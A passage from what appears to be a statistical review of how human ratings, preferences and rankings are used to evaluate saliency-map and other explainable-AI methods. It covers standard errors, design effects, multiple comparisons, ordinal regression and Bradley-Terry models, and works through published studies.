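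All of these links come from just 12 classes, and the statistical model allowed for differences between people but not for other differences between classes. A person who guesses 75% every time will do well on a class where the network's accuracy is 75% and badly on one where it is 40%, whatever the maps look like. If the classes that were easy to guess happened to have well-centred maps, the metric would appear to predict how well people did even if the maps had no effect.

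### Ratings against performance

The most direct way to test whether ratings predict usefulness is to have a person rate an explanation and then check whether the same explanation helped that person. Hase and Bansal (2020) did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with text and tables, not with saliency maps of images. Their 32 students learned how a classifier behaves, predicted its outputs, then saw explanations and predicted again. One classifier judged film reviews, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

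Besides LIME and Anchor, the explanations included a similar training example (prototype), a series of small edits that reverses the classifier's decision (decision boundary), and a combination of all four (composite). The table compares the average ratings with the change in correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Rating, text | Change, text | Rating, tables | Change, tables |
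|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |

Ratings and usefulness differ most clearly for the composite explanation, which ranks second in the ratings for tables and last in usefulness. But LIME has the highest rating for tables and is the only method with a statistically significant benefit there. The changes are uncertain by roughly 9 to 13 points either way, so most of the order in those columns could be due to chance.

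For individual answers, Hase and Bansal estimated how a student's chance of being correct changes when the rating rises from 4 to 5. The 95% interval was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points for text and −2.6 to +5.3 for tables. They conclude that they found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, but add that they have not shown there is no link. The intervals still allow for a strong link. If each step on the scale added five points, accuracy would be about 30 points higher with explanations rated 7 than with those rated 1.

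Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found a sharper conflict, though this study didn't use saliency maps either. People judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Each of 65 participants used two types of explanation, one that showed four similar plates and one that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

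| Result | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the ingredients, but were much better at noticing the AI's errors with the similar plates. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results. But the preference depended on the task. When 183 other people only had to predict the AI's answer, 62% preferred the similar plates.

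How much the preferred explanation costs depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the list of ingredients gains 3 points in a share p of cases and loses 15 points in the rest. It comes out ahead when

0.03 · p > 0.15 · (1 − p), so when p > 0.83

At 75% accuracy, the two types of explanation were nearly equal overall, and with a much more accurate AI the popular one might even be better. This calculation is rough, because the 3-point gain could be due to chance, while the 15-point loss was statistically significant. But it shows why preferring the wrong explanation matters most where errors are common or serious.

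In the same experiment, ratings were misleading about how to explain the AI's advice, but they matched accuracy on whether to explain it at all. People who saw explanations found the AI more helpful than people who got advice without them (3.78 against 3.26), and they also answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%).

### When ratings do match performance

The best evidence for ratings comes from *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues. They took 60 photographs and blacked out all but the 5% of each that one of four sources marked as most important. Two sources were saliency methods: Grad-CAM, and XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over connected regions. The other two were the eye movements of earlier participants and the areas those participants had outlined. People read a word such as "desert" and decided as fast as they could whether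 the visible part matched it. Afterwards, 32 of them rated how well each part depicted its category, from 1 to 10.

Each cell below gives the error rate in the second and harder of two experiments, followed by the average rating.

| Photographs | Eye movements | Drawn areas | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 4.0%, 9.4 | 4.2%, 9.7 | 15.0%, 6.7 | 7.5%, 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | 6.2%, 7.0 | 9.0%, 6.8 | 6.0%, 7.2 | 16.2%, 4.5 |
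| Landscapes | 12.9%, 7.2 | 10.4%, 7.0 | 15.0%, 7.0 | 19.4%, 5.7 |

Across the twelve cells, the correlation between errors and ratings is −0.79. Which saliency method was better depended on the type of image, and the ratings reflected this. XRAI was better for objects, where Grad-CAM often showed the foot of a lighthouse and hid the top. Grad-CAM was better for indoor scenes, where XRAI picked out table legs and dark computer screens. Reaction times followed much the same pattern. The ratings separated the methods more clearly than errors or reaction times did.

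Two features of the design probably explain this success. The rating question was almost the same as the task, since a part that depicts a desert well is one in which people can recognise a desert. The raters had also just tried the task with the same pictures, so they knew which ones were hard. People who rate whether a map explains a network have neither advantage.

People could do the task without understanding the network. When Müller and colleagues had the network classify the same parts, its results largely matched people's judgements for the Grad-CAM and XRAI selections but differed for the parts humans had selected, which had the highest average ratings. The parts people rated highly helped a person recognise the scene but didn't always help the network.

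Newer results for other kinds of explanation are mixed. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), clinical users' average trust score was 7.3 for AI without explanations and 8.8 with them, and trust followed the same pattern as utility. One participant trusted the system despite poor results, which the researchers call misplaced trust. By contrast, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more a language model's explanation convinced people that its answer was correct, the worse they were at spotting wrong answers. People gave the highest helpfulness ratings to explanations the model wrote afterwards, independently of how it had reached the answer, and the lowest to its actual reasoning traces, which 56.5% of responses called helpful.

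Müller's review found that saliency maps often raised people's reported trust without improving their work with the AI. The choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect on performance. If methods barely differ in usefulness for a given task, even careful ratings cannot predict the differences. A low correlation between ratings and usefulness may therefore be due as much to the similarity of the methods as to poor judgment by the raters.

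*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used a design that could give a clearer answer for individual maps. 200 people first tried to identify which object in a photograph a saliency map was for, then learned the correct object and assessed the map. With both answers for the same map, researchers can check whether people also give lower ratings to the maps they misread.

### Why ask people at all?

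Asking people is the only way to measure their satisfaction. If the aim is to find out whether radiologists like a display or find it tiring, their answers are the result, not a substitute for some other measurement. Kares and colleagues make this point even though they could learn little about usefulness from their own ratings.

Ratings may also predict whether people will use an explanation in the first place. In most objective tests, participants have to study the maps because the task is about them. At work, they can ignore them. Buçinca and colleagues stress that people avoid mental effort even in serious decisions, and they accept that preference and trust may indicate whether someone will pay attention to an explanation. As a rough model,

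benefit in practice = share of cases in which people use the explanation × benefit when they use it

Suppose one map improves decisions by 10 points but people look at it in only 30% of cases, while another improves them by 5 points and people look at it in 80%. Averaged over all cases, the first map improves decisions by 3 points and the second by 4. The first would still score higher on an objective test that forces everyone to look. Researchers would still have to show that higher ratings lead to more use, and the best evidence would be a record of what people open and read.

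Distrust can be harmful too. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work in which maps that made no sense to people made them distrust a network even when it performed well. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that this stops people from dismissing correct advice.

People can also accept false explanations. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which everyone judged the same biased model. People trusted the model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful explanations revealed it. A developer who selected explanations by trust ratings would have chosen the misleading ones. Repeatedly keeping whichever version people trust more has the same effect as deliberately choosing misleading explanations. The risk is greater when developers optimise maps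 for predicted ratings.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses the same danger in language models, using the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right. A map highlighting the animal's muzzle would similarly have hidden the wolf classifier's reliance on snow.

This objection applies whenever researchers present trust as a sign of quality, but not when satisfaction is itself the goal. Buçinca and colleagues argue that explanations should produce the right amount of trust, and an average can't show whether they do. If an explanation raises trust from 3 to 4 for both correct and incorrect predictions, the average rises by a point, but people are no better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Researchers can check for this by reporting trust separately for correct and incorrect predictions and comparing the difference with that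 among people who saw no explanation.

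## When do average ratings support a ranking of methods?

Even when researchers want to measure satisfaction or justification, average ratings support a ranking only if the gaps between methods are too large to be due to chance. It must also make sense to average answers such as "agree" and "disagree". The justification ratings from 2021 are a good test case because Samuel and colleagues ranked nine methods with very similar averages.

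### One gap, three possible standard errors

The standard error of a difference is how much it would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new ratings. For two methods with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and n independent ratings each, it is

SE = √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. GradientSHAP had the highest average rating (3.38, standard deviation 1.08) and Integrated Gradients the lowest (3.11, standard deviation 1.16). Whether that gap could easily be chance depends on the sample size, which the paper doesn't report.

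Suppose each method had its own 24-question survey and 22 people answered it, which is within the reported range. That makes 22 × 24 = 528 ratings per method. If the ratings were all independent, the standard error would be 0.069 and the gap of 0.27 would be 3.9 standard errors, which would be strong evidence.

But 22 people can't supply 528 independent opinions, since a lenient person gives 24 lenient ratings. If each person gives m ratings, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings from the same person, the variance of a method's average grows by a factor called the design effect:

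design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

With m = 24 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 5.6. The 528 ratings are then equivalent to about 94 independent ones, and the gap shrinks to 1.7 standard errors. The value of ρ is a guess, but even with ρ = 0.1 the gap would be only 2.2 standard errors.

A single survey may also have covered all nine methods. Each method would then have only about 528 / 9 ≈ 59 ratings.

| Assumption | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Typical gap between best and worst if all nine methods were equally good |
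|---|---|---|---|
| 528 independent ratings per method | 0.069 | 3.9 | 0.14 |
| 528 ratings per method from 22 people, ρ = 0.2 | 0.163 | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| 59 independent ratings per method | 0.206 | 1.3 | 0.43 |

A ranking by average rating always puts one method first and another last, even when all the methods are equally good. With 59 ratings per method, or with 528 correlated ones, the average ratings of nine equally good methods would typically be further apart than those of the nine methods in the paper.

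Ratings of the same photograph are also related. If the methods were rated on different sets of photographs, a method could have gained a few hundredths of a point just by having more photographs of gorillas and fewer of whales.

### Thirty-six comparisons

A strict ranking of nine methods orders all 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and researchers tested each pair at the usual 5% level, they would find at least one "significant" difference more than half the time. The same problem arises if they compare only the top and bottom methods, chosen after seeing the results.

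The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 36 pairs that gives 0.14%, so a difference has to exceed about 3.2 standard errors instead of 2. Tukey's test, designed for comparing all pairs of averages, requires about 3.1 standard errors.

If we assume 528 independent ratings per method, only two of the 36 pairs pass the stricter limit. In those pairs, GradientSHAP and FullGrad each beat Integrated Gradients. They would also beat DeepLIFT if its standard deviation of 1.67 is a misprint for 1.17. Under the other two assumptions, no pair passes.

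The average ratings can't reliably separate first place from second. GradientSHAP leads FullGrad by 0.02 points, or 0.3 standard errors with 528 independent ratings per method. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to +0.15. If GradientSHAP were truly better by 0.02, it would come out ahead in only about 62% of such studies. Detecting a difference this small with 80% probability would take roughly 48,000 independent ratings per method.

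Another experiment in the same paper had a much clearer winner. Samuel and colleagues showed raters five photographs of the same kind of bird with their saliency maps and asked how strongly they agreed that the maps focused on the same or similar parts. FullGrad averaged 4.51, and the runner-up, Contrastive Excitation Backprop, averaged 3.92. That gap is 3.7 standard errors even with only 59 ratings per method, so FullGrad's first place for consistency holds under all three assumptions.

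### Are the steps between answers equal?

An average treats the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" as equal to the step from "disagree" to "neither agree nor disagree", but raters may not. Suppose method A gets the ratings 3, 3, 3, 3 and method B gets 2, 2, 4, 5. B leads by 3.25 to 3. Now suppose the five answers are worth 1, 1.5, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, because people see disagreeing as far worse than being neutral. With the same ratings, A now leads by 3.5 to 2.875.

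To see when this can happen, let d_k be the size of the step from answer k to answer k + 1, and let F_A(k) be the share of A's ratings that are k or lower. Then

mean of A − mean of B = Σ over k of d_k · (F_B(k) − F_A(k))

In the example this comes to 0.5·d₂ − 0.5·d₃ − 0.25·d₄, so A leads whenever d₂ is larger than d₃ + d₄/2. If F_B(k) were at least as large as F_A(k) for every k, A could never fall behind, whatever the step sizes. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for this condition, known as stochastic dominance, before comparing averages. In one of their invented examples, college students report being sad more often than Marines on average, but the averages don't show that more Marines answer "never" and more also answer "always".

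In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to use sliders to show how far apart they considered the answers on a 0–10 scale of life satisfaction. The researchers scored how uneven the steps were, from 0 (all steps equal) to 1 (a single step takes up the whole scale). The average was between 0.15 and 0.20, and scores above 0.5 were rare.

The spacing that put A ahead scores 0.43 on this measure, which is unusual. But A and B tie under a much milder spacing, with the answers worth 1, 2.03, 3.29, 4.09 and 5, which scores only 0.10.

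Kaiser and Lepinteur also reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About a quarter could change sign under realistic spacing between the answers. Statistically significant main findings almost never changed sign, but about 85% of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose their significance. Uneven spacing therefore mostly threatens differences that already had weak statistical evidence, which includes almost all of those in the 2021 justification ranking. Researchers can help readers check whether a ranking depends on the spacing by publishing how many raters chose each of the five answers for each method.

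### The case for averages, and the alternative

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to treat ordered answers as numbers. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles mentioning "Likert" in three psychology journals and found that every one that analysed ordered answers treated them as numbers. They show that this can produce false differences, hide real ones and reverse the order of two groups, and that averaging several items doesn't solve the problem.

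However, Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, cites studies since the 1930s in which ordinary tests of averages worked well with such data. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* by Sullivan and Artino (2013), which Samuel and colleagues cite, accepts this defence. A simulation study, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, also favours the ordinary tests and suggests samples about 25% larger to compensate for a modest loss of sensitivity.

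The two sides are partly answering different questions. A test for a difference between average answers can have the right rate of false alarms even if the average is a poor summary of what people think. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) makes a similar distinction between concerns about measurement and the assumptions of a statistical test. The choice of analysis will rarely change the order of methods when the gaps between their averages are large. It might change the order when the gaps are a few hundredths of a point, but gaps that small don't support a ranking anyway.

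The main alternative is ordinal regression. In its most common form, the cumulative model, each rater has an opinion somewhere on a continuous scale, and thresholds divide that scale into the available answers. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain the model in a tutorial for psychologists. The probability of answer k is

P(Y = k) = Φ(τ_k − η) − Φ(τ_{k−1} − η)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ_k is the threshold between answers k and k + 1. The lowest answer has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one. For ratings of saliency maps, η can be the sum of a method effect, a photograph effect and a rater effect, as in the formula for quality scores.

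For example, let the four thresholds of a five-point item be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. With η = 0, a rater agrees or strongly agrees 31% of the time. A method that is better by 0.5 raises this to 50%, and a rater who is stricter by 0.5 brings it back to 31%. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so they don't have to be evenly spaced.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, compared this approach with a similar model of averages. They simulated ratings of computer-generated texts with a known difference between two systems. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect the difference, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the model of averages did with 100. However, the ordinal model had an advantage because the researchers had generated the ratings with an ordinal model.

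Some studies of explanations already use ordinal regression. Schuff and colleagues applied a version with effects for participants and sentences to their 7,500 ratings of shaded words, and *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) used ordinal regression for ratings of comprehension and mental effort. The method doesn't assume equal steps between ratings, but it usually assumes that opinions follow a bell curve with the same spread for every method being rated. If one method divides raters and another doesn't, a basic cumulative model can also get the order wrong. A sensible check is to run both analyses and claim an order only where they agree.

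### Raters who use the scale differently

Two people with the same opinion can give different ratings. In *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) simulated five raters with the same opinion but different habits, such as favouring the middle or the ends of the scale. The raters' answers on a five-point item were 4, 3, 5, 5 and 4. Subtracting each rater's average corrects for strictness but not for a habit of using only the ends of the scale.

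If everyone rates every method, differences in how strictly people rate cancel out, which makes small differences between methods easier to detect. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had 128 people rate seven visualisations, including a saliency map of a circuit board, both with and without a text explanation written by a language model. With the text, average trust in the prediction rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. That is almost exactly the gap between first and last place in the 2021 ranking, but here the difference was 7.1 standard errors.

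That figure is somewhat too optimistic, because the main model allowed some people to be more trusting than others but assumed the text helped everyone equally. The paper also reports the average change per person divided by the standard deviation of those changes, which is 0.387. Multiplying by √128 puts the average change 4.4 standard errors from zero, which is still convincing but much less extreme.

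The same issue arises when people have different tastes in maps. Suppose 22 people each gave 24 ratings to all nine methods, again with a correlation of 0.2 between one person's ratings of the same method. If this correlation came entirely from differences in strictness, the gap of 0.27 would be 4.4 standard errors. If 0.05 of the 0.2 came from personal tastes for particular methods, the gap would be only 2.8 standard errors. A model therefore needs an effect for each combination of rater and method, as Howcroft and Rieser's has.

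If the 22 people rated everything, each would face 216 questions, and what people see first can affect their later answers. In the study by Truss and colleagues, people who began with the bare visualisations gained more from the text than people who began with the text. Randomising the order stops this effect from favouring one method.

### What agreement between raters can and can't show

Researchers often report how closely raters agree. For numeric scores, a common measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from real differences between maps:

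ICC = V_map / (V_map + V_rater + V_noise)

where each V is a variance. Leaving out V_rater gives a version that ignores differences in strictness, which is appropriate if every rater sees every map. For ordered answers, Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible and can handle missing ratings. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement about the same map and D_e is the disagreement expected if ratings were assigned to maps at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

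Average ratings can support a ranking even when individual raters agree little. If single ratings have an ICC of only 0.1, the average of 25 ratings per map has a reliability of 25 × 0.1 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 0.74. A ranking can still be wrong when raters agree closely, because they may all prefer smooth maps.

The standard deviation is a poor substitute for these measures. Taylor and colleagues give the example of "name" and "bridegroom", which both average 4 on a seven-point scale from one gender to the other, although most people choose the middle for "name" and are divided over "bridegroom". Similarly, a map could average 3 because everyone was indifferent or because the raters were split into two camps. Near the top of a scale, a small standard deviation may mean only that raters had no higher answer to give. This may partly explain the standard deviation of 0.71 for FullGrad's consistency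 rating, which averaged 4.51, with 61% of the answers at "strongly agree".

### How many ratings are enough?

Researchers can work this out before they recruit anyone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two methods, each method needs about

n = (z + 0.84)² · (s₁² + s₂²) / δ² × design effect

ratings, where z is the number of standard errors required for significance. For δ = 0.27 and all 36 pairs (z = 3.2), that is about 560 independent ratings per method. If separate groups rate the methods, each person gives 24 ratings and ρ is 0.2, it becomes about 3,150 ratings from 132 people per method, or almost 1,200 people in all.

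Lengthening the survey can't replace recruiting more people, because with ρ = 0.2 one person's ratings are equivalent to at most 1 / 0.2 = 5 independent ones, however many questions they answer. The original 22 people could therefore provide the equivalent of at most 110 independent ratings, and the gap would never exceed 1.8 standard errors.

The value of δ should be the smallest difference that would matter to someone choosing a method, not the gap found in a pilot study. For more complicated designs, Howcroft and Rieser recommend simulating the whole study and provide code for it. They also found that raters agreed more when they had clearer definitions and some training, which can be cheaper than recruiting more people. Many studies skip this planning. For example, *Learning from How Users Interpret* reports that its sample of 122 was everyone with a complete profile from earlier in the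 study.

### Tiers and rank intervals

A rank interval gives all the places a method could plausibly hold. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe how to build one from comparisons between pairs. Among p methods, the interval for one method runs

from (number of methods significantly better) + 1 to p − (number of methods significantly worse)

Their software can compute an interval for a single method or a set of intervals that are all correct at once with 95% confidence. Someone interested only in LIME can use the single interval, but a published ranking needs the joint set. Joint intervals are at least as wide as single ones, as *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) notes in a study of political parties.

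The table applies the formula to both 2021 rankings and counts a difference only if it exceeds 3.2 standard errors. It uses the most generous assumption for the justification ratings (528 independent ratings per method) and the least generous for the consistency ratings (59).

| Method | Justification average | Possible ranks | Consistency average | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 3.38 | 1–8 | 3.90 | 2–8 |
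| FullGrad | 3.36 | 1–8 | 4.51 | 1 |
| Input gradient | 3.26 | 1–9 | 3.79 | 2–9 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 1–9 | 3.22 | 5–9 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 3.19 | 1–9 | 3.71 | 2–9 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.18 | 1–9 | 3.80 | 2–9 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 3.15 | 1–9 | 3.92 | 2–8 |
| DeepLIFT | 3.13 | 1–9 | 3.36 | 2–9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.11 | 3–9 | 3.82 | 2–8 |

For justification, any method except Integrated Gradients could be the best, even under the generous assumption. With 59 ratings per method, every interval would run from 1 to 9.

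Wide intervals can also mean that methods really are tied. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) gives each tied candidate a set of ranks. Two equally good methods at the top each get the ranks 1 and 2, because the slightest change could put either first.

Tiers are easier to read than intervals, but the ratings don't always support them. A boundary between tiers is justified only if every method above it is significantly better than every method below it. The justification ratings have no such boundary. On the generous assumption, GradientSHAP is significantly better than Integrated Gradients, but Grad-CAM isn't significantly different from either, so placing it in the upper or lower tier would be arbitrary. The consistency ratings have one boundary, with FullGrad above it and the other eight methods unranked below it.

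## Can choices and answers to different questions be combined into one ranking?

A method's win rate depends partly on which methods it is compared with. Grad-CAM's win rate was 80% in the LEGO study, where it was compared only with LIME, and an implied 23% in Zhao and Chan's test, where it was compared with three newer methods. Even within a single study, one strong competitor can change a win rate by ten points.

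### Taking away one rival

In the photograph survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues, every pair of methods met equally often, and the similar training examples pulled down the win rates of all their rivals. Suppose that the five highlighting methods lost to the examples equally often, so that each won 10.4% of those comparisons. If x is Grad-CAM++'s win rate against the other four highlighting methods, its overall rate of 50.8% gives

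50.8 = (10.4 + 4x) / 5, so x ≈ 61

Overall win rates can't confirm the assumption of equal losses, but they limit the possible values of x. The five methods' win rates against the examples must average 10.4%, so Grad-CAM++'s own rate was between 0 and 52%, which puts x between 50.5% and 63.5%.

For heartbeats, Grad-CAM++ won 42.0% and the input gradient 40.4%, so both look unpopular. By the same calculation, they would have won about 55% and 53% without the examples, even though nobody's opinion of them would have changed.

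### From win rates to strengths

The Bradley-Terry model separates a method's appeal from its schedule. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to work on chess by Zermelo in 1928, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. Each method i has a strength θ_i, and

P(i beats j) = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j))

The chance that one method beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Two equal methods each win half the time, a method that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance.

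If every pair of methods is compared equally often, each method's total number of wins is enough to estimate the strengths in the model. The published win rates for photographs are therefore sufficient. In the table, SHAP's strength is set to zero.

| Method | Win rate in the survey | Rate without the examples, assuming equal losses | Strength θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | – | 2.50 |
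| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | 61% | 0.65 |
| LIME | 47.7% | 57% | 0.53 |
| Input gradient | 39.4% | 47% | 0.22 |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 46% | 0.20 |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 40% | 0 |

For the examples against Grad-CAM++, the model gives exp(2.50) / (exp(2.50) + exp(0.65)) = 12.18 / (12.18 + 1.92), or 86%. It also gives Grad-CAM++ an average of 60% against the other four highlighting methods, close to the 61% from the simpler assumption.

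In this survey, the strengths rank the methods in the same order as the win rates. The model is more useful when methods are compared with different sets of methods. For example, a seventh method compared only with SHAP and Anchor that won 60% of the time would rank second by win rate, ahead of Grad-CAM++. Its strength would be about 0.5, just below LIME's.

This convenience depends on strong assumptions. One is that a single number describes each method, which means the odds must multiply. The odds are 6.4 to 1 for the examples against Grad-CAM++ and 1.9 to 1 for Grad-CAM++ against SHAP, so this assumption implies odds of about 12 to 1 for the examples against SHAP, which raters' actual choices may not match.

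The model also treats every choice as independent once the strengths are known, which is doubtful when one person answers 15 questions.

For choices among more than two maps, the usual extension relies on what Hamilton and colleagues call Luce's Choice Axiom, which implies that adding an option doesn't change the relative popularity of the others. Suppose raters split evenly between maps A and B, and then a near copy of B is added. Under the axiom, each map would get a third of the votes. It seems more likely that the two versions of B would split B's half of the votes, as the two versions of SS-CAM may have split theirs.

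A ranking built from choices also needs a rule for ties. In *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (2024), 60 people each made 18 choices between explanations that consist of part of a graph. The researchers gave each tie a weight of one sixth when they estimated the strengths of three methods. The resulting order matched two computed metrics, but a match across only three methods is weak support for the metrics.

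Another problem is that a method that wins every comparison gets an infinite estimated strength. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses the model to estimate which changes people would rather make to their circumstances. It starts from a bell-shaped prior, which pulls extreme strengths towards the middle and keeps them finite.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

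Sometimes no order fits the choices at all. Suppose that 30 raters order three maps of the same photograph as follows.

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Grad-CAM | LIME | Input gradient |
| 8 | LIME | Input gradient | Grad-CAM |
| 10 | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |

Raters prefer Grad-CAM to LIME by 22 to 8, LIME to the input gradient by 20 to 10, and the input gradient to Grad-CAM by 18 to 12. Each rater's own order is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever map a ranking puts first, there is another map that most raters prefer to it.

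Overall win rates don't show which method wins a direct comparison. Grad-CAM has the highest win rate, at 57%, while LIME and the input gradient have 47% each. Yet Grad-CAM lost 60% of its comparisons with the input gradient. The Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same totals, predicts that Grad-CAM would win 57% of them. Without LIME in the study, the input gradient would have ranked first.

The model provides a way to check this. It implies that a cycle is equally likely in either direction, so the product of the three win probabilities must be the same both ways round. Here the products differ, with 0.73 × 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.29 one way and 0.27 × 0.33 × 0.40 = 0.04 the other. Readers can only run this check if a study publishes the result for every pair of methods.

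### Twenty people and four maps

In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) had raters rank saliency maps from their own method, Grad-CAM, LIME and a version of SHAP that divides photographs into rectangles. Their method computes Shapley values for regions of a photograph. It forms these regions by repeatedly merging neighbouring areas of similar colour.

Twenty graduate students with a background in machine learning each ranked the four maps from most to least helpful for each of four pictures (a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench), which gave 80 rankings.

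| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank | Gap to ShapBPT | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 | 0.62 | 0.079 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 | 0.77 | 0.092 |
| SHAP with rectangles | 6% | 3.24 | 1.45 | 0.000081 |

The Friedman test checks whether mean ranks differ more than they would by chance. For n rankings of m methods with mean ranks r_j, it computes

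S = 12n / (m(m + 1)) · Σ over j of (r_j − (m + 1)/2)²

If people had no preferences, each of the four mean ranks would be close to 2.5 and S would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. Rashid and colleagues report an S of 19.56, which shows that at least one method differs from the others, but not which one.

The Nemenyi test then compares the methods in pairs. In the version that Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe, two methods differ significantly if the gap between their mean ranks is at least

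z* · √(m(m + 1) / (6n))

where z* allows for the number of pairs and is 2.64 for four methods. Only the gap between ShapBPT and the rectangular version passes the usual 5% level. Rashid and colleagues call the other two "marginally significant" because they pass at 10%.

The reported results don't fit 80 independent rankings. With n = 80, the mean ranks in the table give S = 51, and the significance threshold for gaps is 0.54, which all three exceed. With n = 20, the threshold is 1.08, and only the largest gap exceeds it. The researchers may have combined each student's four rankings into one before testing. The paper doesn't mention this, but it would be a sensible way to handle repeated answers from the same person. Combining the rankings could also explain why LIME has a larger gap than Grad-CAM but a higher p-value.

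The study gives good evidence that people prefer regions that follow the shapes in the picture over rectangular ones, but only weak evidence that they prefer ShapBPT to Grad-CAM or LIME. In later discussions, participants said they liked ShapBPT's crisp maps with little noise or blur, which is partly a judgement of how the maps are displayed.

The Nemenyi test has the same weakness as a win rate, because its result for two methods depends on which others are included. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a researcher who compares a new method with an old one and adds some weaker variants of the new method. Suppose there are three variants, and the new and old methods each beat the other half the time. When the new method wins, its variants also beat the old one, which comes fifth. When the old method wins, the new one comes second. The mean ranks are then 1.5 for the new method and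 3 for the old, although the two are evenly matched.

Benavoli and colleagues also found this with real data. On 54 datasets, two classifiers differed significantly when tested alongside one pair of other classifiers (z = 3.06) but not alongside another pair (z = 2.46). *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) adds that the test counts a marginal win as much as a substantial one. Benavoli and colleagues recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which use only the results of the two methods being compared.

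### One total for different photographs and raters

Stefanowski also reports each method's total points from the 148 completed animal surveys. ProtoPNet, which looks for typical parts of training images, received 1,045 points. ACE, which looks for recurring visual concepts, received 763, and RISE, which covers random parts of the photograph, received 643.

The ranking varied by animal. ProtoPNet won for most of them, most clearly for the zebra, panda and tiger, but ACE won for the bison and almost tied for the elephant. Respondents had also marked which features they considered most important for recognising each animal. Those who expected to see the elephant's trunk tended to choose ACE, while those who expected the hippo's mouth or the tiger's stripes tended to give ProtoPNet more points. People apparently favoured the method that highlighted the features they expected, so a different selection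 of animals could produce a different total.

Experience with explanation methods affected respondents' preferences, while most other differences between respondents had little effect. People who had used such methods preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, and people without that experience preferred ACE, so the overall winner depends on who fills in the survey. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of experienced people and 45% of inexperienced people choose ProtoPNet over ACE. ProtoPNet then wins only if more than a third of the respondents are experienced. If the maps are meant for the general public, surveying students and research staff could produce the wrong winner, and it would be better to publish the two groups' results separately.

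### The same methods on three questions

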